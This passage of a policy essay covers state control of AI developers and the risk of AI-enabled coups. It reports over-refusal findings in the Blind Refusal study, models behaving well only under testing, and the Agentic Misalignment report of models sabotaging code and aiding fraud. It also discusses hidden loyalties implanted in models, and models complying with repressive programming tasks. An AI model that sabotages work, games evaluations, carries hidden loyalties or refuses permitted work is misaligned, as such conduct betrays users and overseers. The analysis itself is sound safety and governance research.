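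State control of the Academy did not keep its best people there, and knowledge the state had paid for moved easily into a private business. Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, led the Academy's Wu Dao project, which in 2021 produced one of the largest language models of its time. He had also helped found Zhipu, which grew out of his university research group and later became one of China's leading AI developers.

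Zhipu has many state shareholders. City investment funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu announced investments in March 2025, and a Shanghai fund followed in July. Beijing funds had invested earlier, as had the private companies Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese cities compete for AI companies, and each fund mainly wants jobs and offices in its own area, so the funds would need a common instruction from above to act as one owner. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so it must now also satisfy investors who want a profit.

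DeepSeek developed without state investors. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Officials quickly took an interest when its R1 model became famous in January 2025. Liang met the premier that month and attended a meeting with Xi Jinping in February. In March, The Information, a technology news site, reported that High-Flyer was holding some employees' passports to prevent foreign travel. The state had apparently gained some control over where staff could travel without owning a stake in the company.

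Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company, instead of Nvidia's, according to an August 2025 Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model, and the release was delayed. If the report is accurate, officials could influence which chips DeepSeek tried but could not make training work on Huawei's.

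The table applies the six control rights to the three laboratories. The entries describe ordinary practice, and the state could ask for more in a crisis.

| Control right | Beijing Academy of AI | Zhipu | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of weights | Yes | Only of published models, like anyone else | Only of published models, like anyone else |
| Access | Yes | By download or as a customer | By download or as a customer |
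| Permitted uses | Yes | Through laws and content rules | Through laws and content rules |
| Release to the Chinese public | Yes | Through registration | Through registration |
| Research direction | Through budgets and appointments | Some influence through investors and contracts | Pressure over the choice of chips |
| Hiring and movement of staff | Hiring and pay, but staff can leave | Officials can restrict travel | Reported limits on travel |

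Zhipu has state shareholders, but its column is almost the same as DeepSeek's because most of Beijing's power over both companies comes from law and administration.

### Why Beijing might prefer to steer

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little reason to seize companies it can already influence, and that seizing them could do harm. China's leading developers depend on elite engineers, open research networks, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. As in the United States, a takeover could drive away the best researchers, and the laboratory could then fall behind despite privileged access to state computing. The essay calls this a paradox of control, because Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can but cannot compel good research.

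Official policy gives the argument some support. The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 reaffirmed the place of private companies in China's economy, and planning documents promise them talent, better pay systems and computing power. The Cairo Review takes these promises as a sign that officials know they need private teams. But governments often promise businesses more than they deliver, so DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei chips is better evidence, though it is only one case.

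The essay gives five conditions under which Beijing might go further:

- one company becomes indispensable and resists official guidance
- a model causes a serious security or political incident
- war or severe sanctions threaten
- American developers cross a dangerous threshold while China relies on companies whose interests differ from the state's
- leading developers escape official control by using foreign clusters or foreign capital

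Even then, it expects officials to start with stricter licences, compulsory government access, control over computing and direct instructions, and to take formal ownership only if these fail.

Manus roughly fits the condition about foreign capital, and Beijing responded as the essay predicts, by blocking a sale rather than taking over the company. But if officials can issue instructions, compel access and control computing whenever they choose, private ownership may protect a company only while the state has no strong reason to interfere.

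### Whether military–civil fusion makes the distinction empty

Military–civil fusion is the Chinese policy of joining the defence and civilian economies so that the country's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can draw on both. Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi made it central to his defence policy. The view opposing the Cairo Review's is that fusion leaves no meaningful difference between a private Chinese laboratory and a state one.

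Cheung and Lau (2025) come close to this view in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. They describe DeepSeek as moving "deeper into the orbit of the Party-state", and they think that, given military-civil fusion, the military was bound to use its models eventually.

Chinese law strengthens the argument. A 2017 statute requires all organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a company could not expect an independent court to protect it as Judge Lin protected Anthropic. Executives also know the risk of annoying the leadership. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, disappeared from public view for about three months after he criticised financial regulators in 2020. On this view, officials rarely need to give orders because managers already know what is expected.

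Procurement records can be used to test both views because they show how the PLA gets its AI. In 2020 it was still buying on a small scale. An earlier study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found 343 contracts for AI equipment among more than 66,000 procurement records from that year.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that had won at least two, 243 (72 percent) were companies that reported no state ownership.

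State-owned enterprises received about 63 percent of the money with a known recipient type and value, while companies reporting no state ownership received about 26 percent. The average contract was worth about $747,000 for a state-owned enterprise and about $170,000 for a company reporting no state ownership. Eleven of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the defence sector.

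Fusion has probably not merged the two economies, because the military's traditional suppliers still dominate the large contracts. But so many private companies bid for contracts that they probably don't work separately from the military either. Companies reporting no state ownership won 61 percent of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for, and state-owned enterprises won 63 percent. The true success rates are unknown, because each record lists only the three most competitive bidders.

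McFaul and colleagues accept that many companies with "no reported state ownership" almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. iFlytek Digital had the most contracts in this group, with 20. Its former parent, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, helped to build state surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. iFlytek gave up its shares in the company in 2021, but the new owners included iFlytek executives. The data also leave out secret contracts, which may be the most important ones.

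Few of these suppliers build frontier models, so the records cover the defence industry better than they cover laboratories such as DeepSeek. The best evidence about the laboratories is which models the PLA requests by name. Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Taipei Times (2025) carried a Reuters report on a dozen PLA tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, though Reuters could not verify every tender that the Jamestown researchers had seen.

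Some of the requests were for demanding military work. McFaul and Bresnick report that in August 2025 a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths. Other units wanted DeepSeek models for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles, psychological operations and a training range where AI would practise cyberattacks. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, published in February 2026, describes a military that builds prototypes and buys quickly.

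None of this proves that DeepSeek worked for the PLA. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, points out that most Chinese developers publish their weights. A military contractor can download a DeepSeek model and build it into a weapon without telling DeepSeek. Private contractors won most of the DeepSeek projects that Cheung and Lau examined. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, but the US government did not publish its evidence. A year later, The Cairo Review still reported no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories were deeply involved with the military. It contrasted them with Anthropic, whose engineers work inside the NSA.

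Published weights therefore weaken both sides' evidence. The PLA can use DeepSeek's models without controlling the company, and DeepSeek has never had to decide in public, as Anthropic did, whether to refuse. If Chinese developers stop publishing their best models, the PLA would have to ask for access, and outsiders might learn whether a company could refuse. In May 2026 the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency said that some previously open Chinese models had moved to closed development.

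The military's treatment of one private supplier also looks more like an ordinary, if harsh, business relationship than a merger. Shanxi 100 Trust, an IT company from China's coal belt, won one of the largest contracts for DeepSeek systems, according to Cheung and Lau. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (QOSHE, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the PLA banned the company from military procurement for a year for submitting false bidding documents. The PLA would not need to punish false bids this way if it controlled the bidder.

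On the evidence, the Cairo Review essay better describes normal times, while the fusion view better predicts what would happen if the leadership insisted. McFaul and Bresnick write that, as far as they know, commercial developers, not the Chinese government, build the country's most capable models. The PLA gets the results but depends on private teams to produce the next model.

### What police contracts did for facial-recognition companies

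*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that government control made companies more inventive in one part of China's AI industry. The study examined whether facial recognition helped Chinese officials suppress unrest, and whether the officials' purchases then helped the companies innovate.

They counted 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, using a database of world news. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies. To see how unrest affected police purchases, they estimated an equation of this form for each prefecture (the level of government below a province) and each quarter:

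AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, such as a large police force, and the quarter effect removes changes that affected the whole country. β then measures how much more than usual a prefecture buys after more unrest than usual. It was about 0.20, so when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

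Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore also used the weather, since a thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but should not affect police budgets months later. When they looked only at the unrest they could predict from the weather and protests elsewhere, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. Police also bought more surveillance cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

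To test whether the technology reduced later protest, the four economists examined whether weather that usually encourages protest had a weaker effect where police already owned more facial recognition. Simply comparing places with more and less of the technology would have been misleading, because police had bought it where they expected trouble. One more standard deviation of protest-friendly weather normally raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation above average, the rise was about 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had cameras as well as AI, the rise shrank by more than half.

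AI that banks, hospitals and schools bought made no clear difference, which suggests that police use was responsible for the reduction. But the estimate for police AI is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Police also chose how much AI to buy, so places with more of it may have differed in ways the study did not measure.

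Companies gained from the contracts. Beraja and colleagues compared each company's software output before and after its first police contract in a prefecture with above-average recent unrest. Two years after the contract, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. These included software for shops and other commercial customers, and the company was three times as likely to start exporting. Other AI companies did not appear to lose out.

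This is probably because a police contract provides data as well as money. A police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, wanted a system covering at least 30 million people. A company that learns to recognise faces from so many images can use the same skill in a product for supermarkets. However, the study counted products without measuring their quality, and its method for telling commercial software from government software was only about 72 percent accurate.

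The result complicates the Cairo Review's warning about control. The Chinese state seems to have got more innovation from buying companies' products than from telling them which chips to use, and buying is a much gentler form of control. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that repression explains most of China's progress in AI, or AI most of its political stability.

Their data also end before chatbots became popular. In a later working paper, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than established democracies to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest at home. There is less evidence on language models. Chinese police are testing DeepSeek to analyse video and prepare case reports, but Cheung and Lau write that most uses are still pilots and that officers mainly use it for basic tasks such as drafting documents. Police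 who download a free model also give its developer no money or data. The cycle that helped the facial-recognition companies may therefore be weaker for DeepSeek.

### State-owned teams in the Gulf

Gulf governments have few domestic private developers to steer, so they have built or bought their own teams. Kalash describes their approach as building AI through sovereign wealth capital. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which trains the Falcon family of language models, belongs to a government research council. The state formally holds all six control rights over the institute, as it would over the hypothetical ministry institute described at the start.

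But the institute trained its largest early model, Falcon 180B, on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. The government of Abu Dhabi could choose the project and publish the result, while an American company ran the machines. If Amazon had ended the service, the institute would have needed another supplier.

G42, also in Abu Dhabi, has state investors, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. American officials worried about G42's links to Chinese companies, and in late 2023 its chief executive said it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The American government thus influenced G42's choice of suppliers and partners without owning any shares in it, even though the chairman was one of the most powerful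 officials in the Emirates.

Saudi Arabia's main state investment fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain, which builds data centres and develops an Arabic language model called ALLaM. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched the company in May 2025, the day before President Trump arrived in Riyadh. During the visit, Humain and Nvidia announced a first order of 18,000 advanced chips. Soon afterwards, Abu Dhabi announced a very large data-centre campus with American partners.

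After the announcements, the chips still needed an American export licence, which has been required since 2023 to send the most advanced AI chips to either country. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. American officials had time to bargain during the six-month wait, and the reporting requirements gave them some information about two companies that other governments control.

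### India's public computing power

India's government relies more on subsidies and less on ownership than the governments of China and the Gulf states. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, pays part of the cost when developers rent computing from private Indian data centres. In April 2025 the government chose the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI to build a national language model and gave it the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months.

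If Sarvam kept every chip busy, it had about 18 million chip-hours of computing. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the main training of its V3 model in 2024, on a slightly weaker chip and without counting experiments. India's support was substantial and could have covered about six such runs. Sarvam presented a model with 105 billion parameters, or weights, in February 2026.

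Kalash thinks the reported plan for a small state stake in Sarvam matters mainly for the principle that a government may ask for shares in a company its computing helped to build. He would put such shares in a separate fund with limited or no voting rights, and keep them away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. On those terms, the stake would give the government almost no control over Sarvam.

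Subsidised computing would give the Indian government more control. A company that needs another six months of subsidised chips has good reason to build what the government wants, such as better support for Indian languages, even if the government owns none of its shares. But that influence weakens if private investors offer to pay for the chips.

### Where a foreign government holds the veto

All these governments depend on chips that American companies design, so Washington can limit teams it neither owns nor regulates.

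| Team | State tie | Computing | What Washington could restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute | Belongs to Abu Dhabi's government | Rented Nvidia chips from Amazon for Falcon 180B | New chips and, with new rules or an order to the provider, cloud services |
| G42 | State investors and a senior official as chairman | Nvidia chips under American licence | Further chips, and the terms for using them |
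| Humain | Belongs to the Saudi state fund | Nvidia chips under American licence | Further chips, and the terms for using them |
| Sarvam | Subsidised computing and a possible small stake | Nvidia chips in Indian data centres | New chips, if it extended licensing to India |

Refusing a chip licence would affect a team's next model much more than its present one. Chips already in a Saudi data centre would keep working, though repairs and software updates might become harder to get. Like the export controls on Fable 5, chip licences give Washington neither a model's weights nor a say over research. But a refusal could keep a state-owned frontier team from growing, and it would then soon fall behind.

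Chip rentals are harder to police than chip shipments, as Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Malaysia has shown. A team can also buy hardware from China, but American officials may then refuse it Nvidia's chips, which is the choice G42 faced.

China is less exposed because it makes its own AI chips, but its best models and even its military still depend partly on American chips. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s, which the United States does not allow China to buy, to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared signals. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, though the requests do not prove that the PLA received it.

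In December 2025, the US government opened a way to license exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, while the Chinese government was discouraging its companies from buying foreign chips. A private Chinese developer that wants H200s therefore needs the US to permit the export and China to tolerate the purchase.

State ties can lead the United States to restrict an AI developer's access to American technology more tightly. In 2025 Washington added Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of AI to its Entity List, citing their role in China's military modernisation. Suppliers now need a licence to send them American technology. The Academy gave the Chinese government more control over its research than a private company would, but that control made it harder for the Academy to obtain the chips it needed.

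## Does government control make a seizure of power more likely?

A leader who wants to keep power illegally needs soldiers to occupy parliament, officials to keep paying salaries, and engineers to keep the electricity and telephone networks running. Plots have failed because enough of these people refused. A government that controls a frontier AI team may eventually have software that can do much of their work instead.

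*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, examines illegitimate seizures of power in which AI systems replace the human helpers that would otherwise be needed. The plotters might be officers who overthrow a government, or an elected president who overrides the courts and cancels elections. Either way, AI would reduce the number of people who have to agree to the plan, perhaps from thousands to the few who control the right systems.

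No AI can yet replace an army or a civil service. The nearest evidence is on a much smaller scale. "AI-tocracy" found that, a year after buying facial recognition, Chinese police were hiring fewer officers. But officers still had to make the arrests, so they could refuse.

According to the paper, three things would make a coup of this kind easier. Leaders could have AI systems built to obey them personally, even when that means breaking the law. Someone could give AI systems hidden loyalties, so that the systems work normally until they have a chance to help that person take power. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and plan with far better advice on strategy, hacking and weapons than anyone trying to stop them.

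### Who gains the opportunity

Who is best placed to exploit these weaknesses depends partly on who controls the developers. The table compares a government-run project, private companies that rely heavily on the state, and companies that could survive without government business. The entries are judgements based on the paper's three risk factors.

| Risk factor | Government-run project | Private companies under heavy state influence | Independent companies |
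|---|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to particular leaders | Head of state, who appoints the project's director | Head of state, if the company gives in | Chief executive, within the company |
| Hidden loyalties | A small group in the project or the agency that guards it | Executives or senior engineers whose AI the state installs | Executives or engineers, though rivals may catch them |
| Exclusive access to the best AI | Head of state and the security agency | The agency and the company's leaders together | The leading company's chief executive, while its lead lasts |

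A president would find it easiest to get personally loyal AI from a government-run project, because he could appoint a director who agreed to build it. The request might not look suspicious, since soldiers already have to obey their commander and the instructions for an AI that follows the president's orders differ by only one word from those for an AI that follows his lawful orders. A private company can refuse a government request, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, but it is less likely to if it needs the state's contracts, chips or permits. Independence from the state removes that pressure, but it also leaves chief executives freer to make their company's AI workforce loyal to them personally.

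Hidden loyalties in a model mostly benefit the people who train it, whoever owns the project. A minister cannot tell from a model's answers whether an engineer has tampered with it. A government that installs one favoured company's AI throughout its army and ministries may therefore give that company's leaders an opportunity to seize power, even from the president, that they would not have had as ordinary suppliers. They might not need to corrupt every system. Davidson and his colleagues point out that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because other forces were reluctant to intervene. Forethought argued in its analysis of centralisation that rival developers offer some protection.

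Every developer has exclusive access to its best model before releasing it. An independent company keeps that advantage until a competitor catches up. The 30-day preview under Trump's June 2026 order gives the government a small, shared version of this advantage. A government-run project could keep its best AI secret for much longer, and its security rules would give it a legitimate reason to tell almost nobody.

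The agency that guarded such a project might also turn against the president. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) cites data on autocrats who lost power between 1950 and 2012. A third fell to coups by the military or other insiders, and only 7 percent to nonviolent mass protests. A ruler who replaced his generals with obedient AI would be safer from them, but he would have to trust whoever maintained the AI.

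State control can shift the risk from one actor to another as well as change its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five independent chief executives has a 1 percent chance of seizing power over some period and the president has a 3 percent chance. The total is about 8 percent. If state control ends the executives' chances and doubles the president's, the total falls to 6 percent, but all of it lies with the person who commands the army. If state control instead raises the president's chance to 10 percent, the total rises to 10 percent. Nobody has reliable figures for these chances, so people who agree about how an AI-enabled coup would work can still disagree about whether state control would make one more likely.

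### When soldiers have refused

Croissant and his colleagues studied what they call the dictator's endgame, in which a mostly peaceful mass movement demands that an autocrat step down, the police cannot contain it, and the autocrat has to turn to the army. They found 40 such cases between 1946 and 2014.

| Army's response | Cases | Leader gone within a year | Democratic transition within three years |
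|---|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale violence against the protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Refused, or sided with the protesters | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged its own coup | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Leaders often fell even when the army fired on the crowds. The larger difference was in how often a democratic transition followed, which was 80 percent of the time when the army refused to fire and 26 percent when it cracked down. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the soldiers' choice, since an army is more likely to abandon a leader who already seems about to lose power.

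Rulers also needed the support of people other than soldiers. In Poland in 1970, the army and police bloodily suppressed a shipyard workers' uprising, but the party leader's colleagues soon removed him. AI that replaced only the troops would have left those colleagues still able to remove him.

Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), a larger study of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, supports both points. When a government had cracked down violently, large-scale defections by its security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's estimated chance of success. But about 48 percent of the nonviolent campaigns that succeeded did so without such defections. In many of the European revolutions of 1989, civilians and bureaucrats changed sides even where the security forces did not. Stephan and Chenoweth warn that their data may miss movements that a government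 crushed at the start, which would make resistance look more successful than it is.

Troops can hinder a seizure of power without openly rebelling. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) counts shirking as a form of defection, and a recent example from South Korea shows how much it can matter. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024. He ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament (Won, 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). Lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances, and within two and a half hours the National Assembly had voted to demand an end to martial law, according to the legal website Just Security. Martial law ended six hours after it began.

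ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* describes soldiers and police officers who carried out the illegal orders half-heartedly, and some who actively resisted. Others did what Yoon wanted. Newsday reports that police chiefs sent about 300 officers to the parliament's entrances, let lawmakers in briefly, and then sealed the grounds. Refusal was partial, but a delay of a couple of hours gave lawmakers enough time to vote. An automated force that promptly carried out the same orders might have emptied the chamber before then.

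Rulers already try to make refusal less likely, for example by splitting the security forces into specialised bodies. According to research summarised in Peace Science Digest, the likelihood of defection in an average country is 76 percent when its forces are minimally divided and 14 percent when they are moderately divided. Rulers also reward loyalty. Researchers at GIGA, a German institute for area studies, found in case studies of Burma, Sudan and East Germany that dictators fell after failing to convince military leaders that they would gain from loyalty and lose from defection. AI soldiers would appeal to a ruler partly because they would need no rewards.

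This history shows that armed people have often been able to stop a ruler by doing nothing, but it includes no case of a ruler who didn't need them. It is also better evidence about autocrats facing huge crowds than about elected leaders who weaken institutions gradually. When leaders do that, few soldiers ever get a clear moment to refuse.

### Whether AI models refuse

AI models can refuse too, and in 2026 several researchers tested how often they do. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, a set of experiments from March, Hall gave five leading models 138 requests modelled on the methods of past authoritarian governments, such as building mass surveillance or finding and targeting critics. The requests had six levels of difficulty. When Hall asked openly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every time. xAI's Grok 4 complied with half the requests, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly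 80 percent.

All five models did badly when the request looked like routine programming. Hall asked them for small changes to software plainly meant for repression, and they nearly always complied. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a database of citizens' social credit scores without questioning its purpose. This is the more worrying result for government use, because a state would probably divide a large project into many dull tasks. Human clerks can also miss the purpose of such tasks, but they might work it out by talking to each other.

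*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on requests to gain power by taking it from someone else. The models usually helped, refusing 23.6 percent of these requests. Refusals rose with the number of people who would lose power, from 13.8 percent when the target was an individual to 41.3 percent when it was a whole society. Across all kinds of request in the study, individual models' average refusal rates ranged from about 1 to 35 percent.

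Some of that help was probably harmless, because the requests specified no illegal means and some involved ordinary rivalries at work. The odds that a model would refuse to help with a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. That could matter in an automated bureaucracy, where most instructions might come from other AI systems.

Neither experiment put a model in the position of the South Korean soldiers. Martorell and colleagues sent each model single messages from ordinary users, told it only to be a helpful assistant, and switched off its step-by-step reasoning. Hall's models had no instructions from an operator. No model in either experiment received an unlawful order from someone it could verify as its president or commanding officer. Hall also accepts that his results cannot show what an insider with special access could get a model to do. A government that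 held a model's weights could retrain the model to stop refusing, whereas a general has no comparable way to remove a soldier's conscience.

Copies of an AI model also behave much more alike than people do. If a plot needs 1,000 soldiers and each independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing or warning somebody, the chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Real soldiers' choices are not independent, because they influence each other, but a plotter still has to worry about the few who disagree. A thousand copies of one model given the same order will usually either all obey or all refuse. A model that reliably refused unlawful orders could therefore be a better check than an army, as long as nobody who wanted those orders carried out could retrain it.

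Current models are also unpredictable when they act on their own. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, helped with fraud and coached whistleblowers. Neither a dictator nor citizens could rely on such models, which might alert the press but might also help with fraud.

A model can also help a ruler by refusing to help the ruler's opponents. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026) analysed requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. Models refused 75.4 percent of them, often despite identifying what was wrong with the rule. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), a report from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that models refused 34 percent of requests for critical flyers and poems about politically restrictive places,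 compared with 14 percent for permissive ones.

The behaviour of Chinese models suggests that a state can get this kind of help without owning a developer. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) gave ten models the same political requests, changing only the country. The Chinese models refused more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse requests for help organising people than requests for help expressing an opinion, even when the planned event was peaceful and supported the government.

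That fits what political scientists have found about Chinese censorship, which tolerates some criticism but suppresses collective action. Liu and colleagues do not claim that regulation caused the pattern, because Chinese models also differ from others in their training data and design. If regulation did cause it, the effect would matter for coups as well as for speech. In Croissant's data, armies usually faced the choice because large crowds had already formed. Citizens who rely on AI that will not help them organise may find it harder to gather such a crowd.

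### Why executives might be the greater danger

Someone can accept all of this and still, like Aschenbrenner, trust a government restrained by courts and elections more than a chief executive. South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and a criminal court convicted him in February 2026. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, but he returned in less than a week. The board had not accused him of a crime, but the contrast still shows how weak a company's internal checks can be.

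Forethought's note on world government argues more generally that corporate governance was not designed to control political power and has not been tested for that purpose. If a company builds AI that obeys its chief executive, the result could be something close to autocracy. If the AI obeys the company's formal governance structure, the chief executive might outwit the board, reach a deal with it, or ignore it. Even if the structure worked as intended, the largest shareholders would have the final say, and they represent very few people.

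Hall illustrates the democratic argument with a request to "streamline content moderation workflows", which could come from an honest official or a censor. The model often cannot distinguish the two. But if the developer decides in advance what its AI will do for a government, a private company has overruled elected officials. According to Hall, Altman has said that he would go to jail before following an unconstitutional order. That is reassuring only if he is a good judge of what the constitution allows, and voters cannot replace him if he isn't.

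However, court rulings and election results take effect only if people carry them out. In 1952 another South Korean president ignored a parliamentary vote to lift martial law. In 2024 the vote succeeded partly because soldiers and police hesitated, and the Constitutional Court did not rule until four months later. If AI replaced those soldiers and police, a president could ignore the judges as well as parliament.

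Whether a seizure of power is more likely under government or company control depends on how much of the work of soldiers and police AI has taken over. Today a president is more likely to seize power than a chief executive, because he already commands the army and police that an executive would have to overcome. But soldiers and police can still refuse his orders. If AI could do the work of armies, a president might be able to seize power without soldiers' consent, and so might an executive who secretly controlled the leading systems. The risk would then depend mostly on who could retrain the systems and whether anyone else could check them. Giving that power to an elected government would at least keep it with people voters had chosen, but would not by itself ensure that voters could later remove them.

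### Could the first developer become a world government?

Forethought's note describes an extreme concentration of power, in which the first AGI project ends up governing the world, even if nobody planned it. Forethought calls the note a work in progress and does not claim that its conclusions are right all things considered.

The argument depends on several conditions. The project must be able to make its AI obey it, since otherwise the AI might take control itself. An intelligence explosion must then follow, in which AI improves AI so quickly that AGI soon leads to superintelligence. The explosion must be large, fast and long-lasting, and depend little on outside suppliers. Finally, others must fail to stop the project while they still can. If all this happened, the project might quickly automate most of the economy, build its own army and disarm other countries without bloodshed. Forethought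 calls these examples speculative.

Some of the conditions clearly did not hold in 2026. Developers still depended on cloud providers and chipmakers. Those suppliers could have stopped a developer that tried to dominate them, or the government could have ordered them to. The best closed models also had only a short lead over open-weight ones, but even a short lead could become decisive during an intelligence explosion. If AI did ten years of research in four months, a competitor four months behind would be ten years behind in technology.

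Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a world government. The company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take control once it looks too powerful. A national government has no such authority above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts of the chip supply chain until they got a copy of the model weights. A state-run project would therefore avoid the main domestic obstacle to a company's rise and face no equivalent one.

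Forethought still thinks this scenario strengthens the case for a government-led project. It expects a government to take over a successful private developer anyway, and fears that a takeover in a crisis would be hasty and exclude other countries. It also thinks a democracy would govern such power better than shareholders would. In its analysis of centralisation, Forethought leaned the other way because it gave more weight to rivals that could restrain one another. The conclusions differ largely because of different assumptions about how far ahead the leading project will get. If one project is certain to pull far ahead, how it governs itself matters much more than how many competitors it once had.

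Forethought's preferred version is a coalition of democratic governments under a temporary agreement, so that a leader who became authoritarian at home would face opposition from the other members. But a coalition would also be harder for outsiders to stop, because it could control the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong countries outside. Those countries might steal the weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack before the coalition became too strong. Forethought therefore proposes that the coalition offer them major benefits from AGI and believable assurances that it would not violate their sovereignty. It is not clear what could make such assurances believable once the coalition no longer had anything to fear from those countries.

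## Could rules bind a government that runs the leading AI project?

Most people who would accept a government-run AI project want strict rules for it. Aschenbrenner relies on courts and Congress, and Forethought prefers a treaty. These rules would have to keep working after the project's leaders had AI that could replace many of the people who enforce them.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes seven safeguards after interviewing experts in AI safety and governance. She assumes that the US government has brought all AGI development into one project under its direct control, and takes no position on whether it should.

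### Seven safeguards for a single project

The first safeguard is fast reporting, because technical staff will be the first to notice a dangerous capability. They would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of capabilities. Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with their managers about safety could take the dispute to an expert panel, anonymously if they wished.

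Second, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, much as any Toyota assembly worker can stop the production line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. One designated official would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis.

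The third and most powerful safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts, with binding authority from an act of Congress. Before each major step, such as starting a large training run or giving a model access to more systems, the team would have to show the board evidence that it was safe, and a supermajority would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this because models may behave well only while people are testing them, and because fear of foreign rivals may tempt leaders to take risks. She accepts that nobody can yet prove the safety of models much more capable than today's, so the project would probably have to pause.

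The other four safeguards deal with distorted judgement and loss of options:

- Auditors and risk forecasters would work separately from the people managing the risks, who might understate them.
- An intelligence office outside the project would track foreign progress, since several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on wrong estimates of German and Soviet work.
- A national laboratory would develop ways to verify an international agreement, so that the government could stop racing if it wanted to.
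- The board would limit how much AI could speed up research, because a thirtyfold speed-up might require thirty times as much human review.

These safeguards are better at preventing accidents than abuse. Hastings-Woodhouse's study does not cover the concentration of power, though she does want a plan for responding to an attempted coup by people inside the project. Her board would judge whether a model was technically safe and leave strategic decisions to others. If a president wanted to use a safe, obedient model to spy on political opponents, the board would have no clear grounds for refusing. The president would also nominate its members, subject to Senate approval.

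### Restraining command, secrecy, money and momentum

A fuller set of rules would have to restrain four powers. The last column of the table is a judgement about how a determined president might respond.

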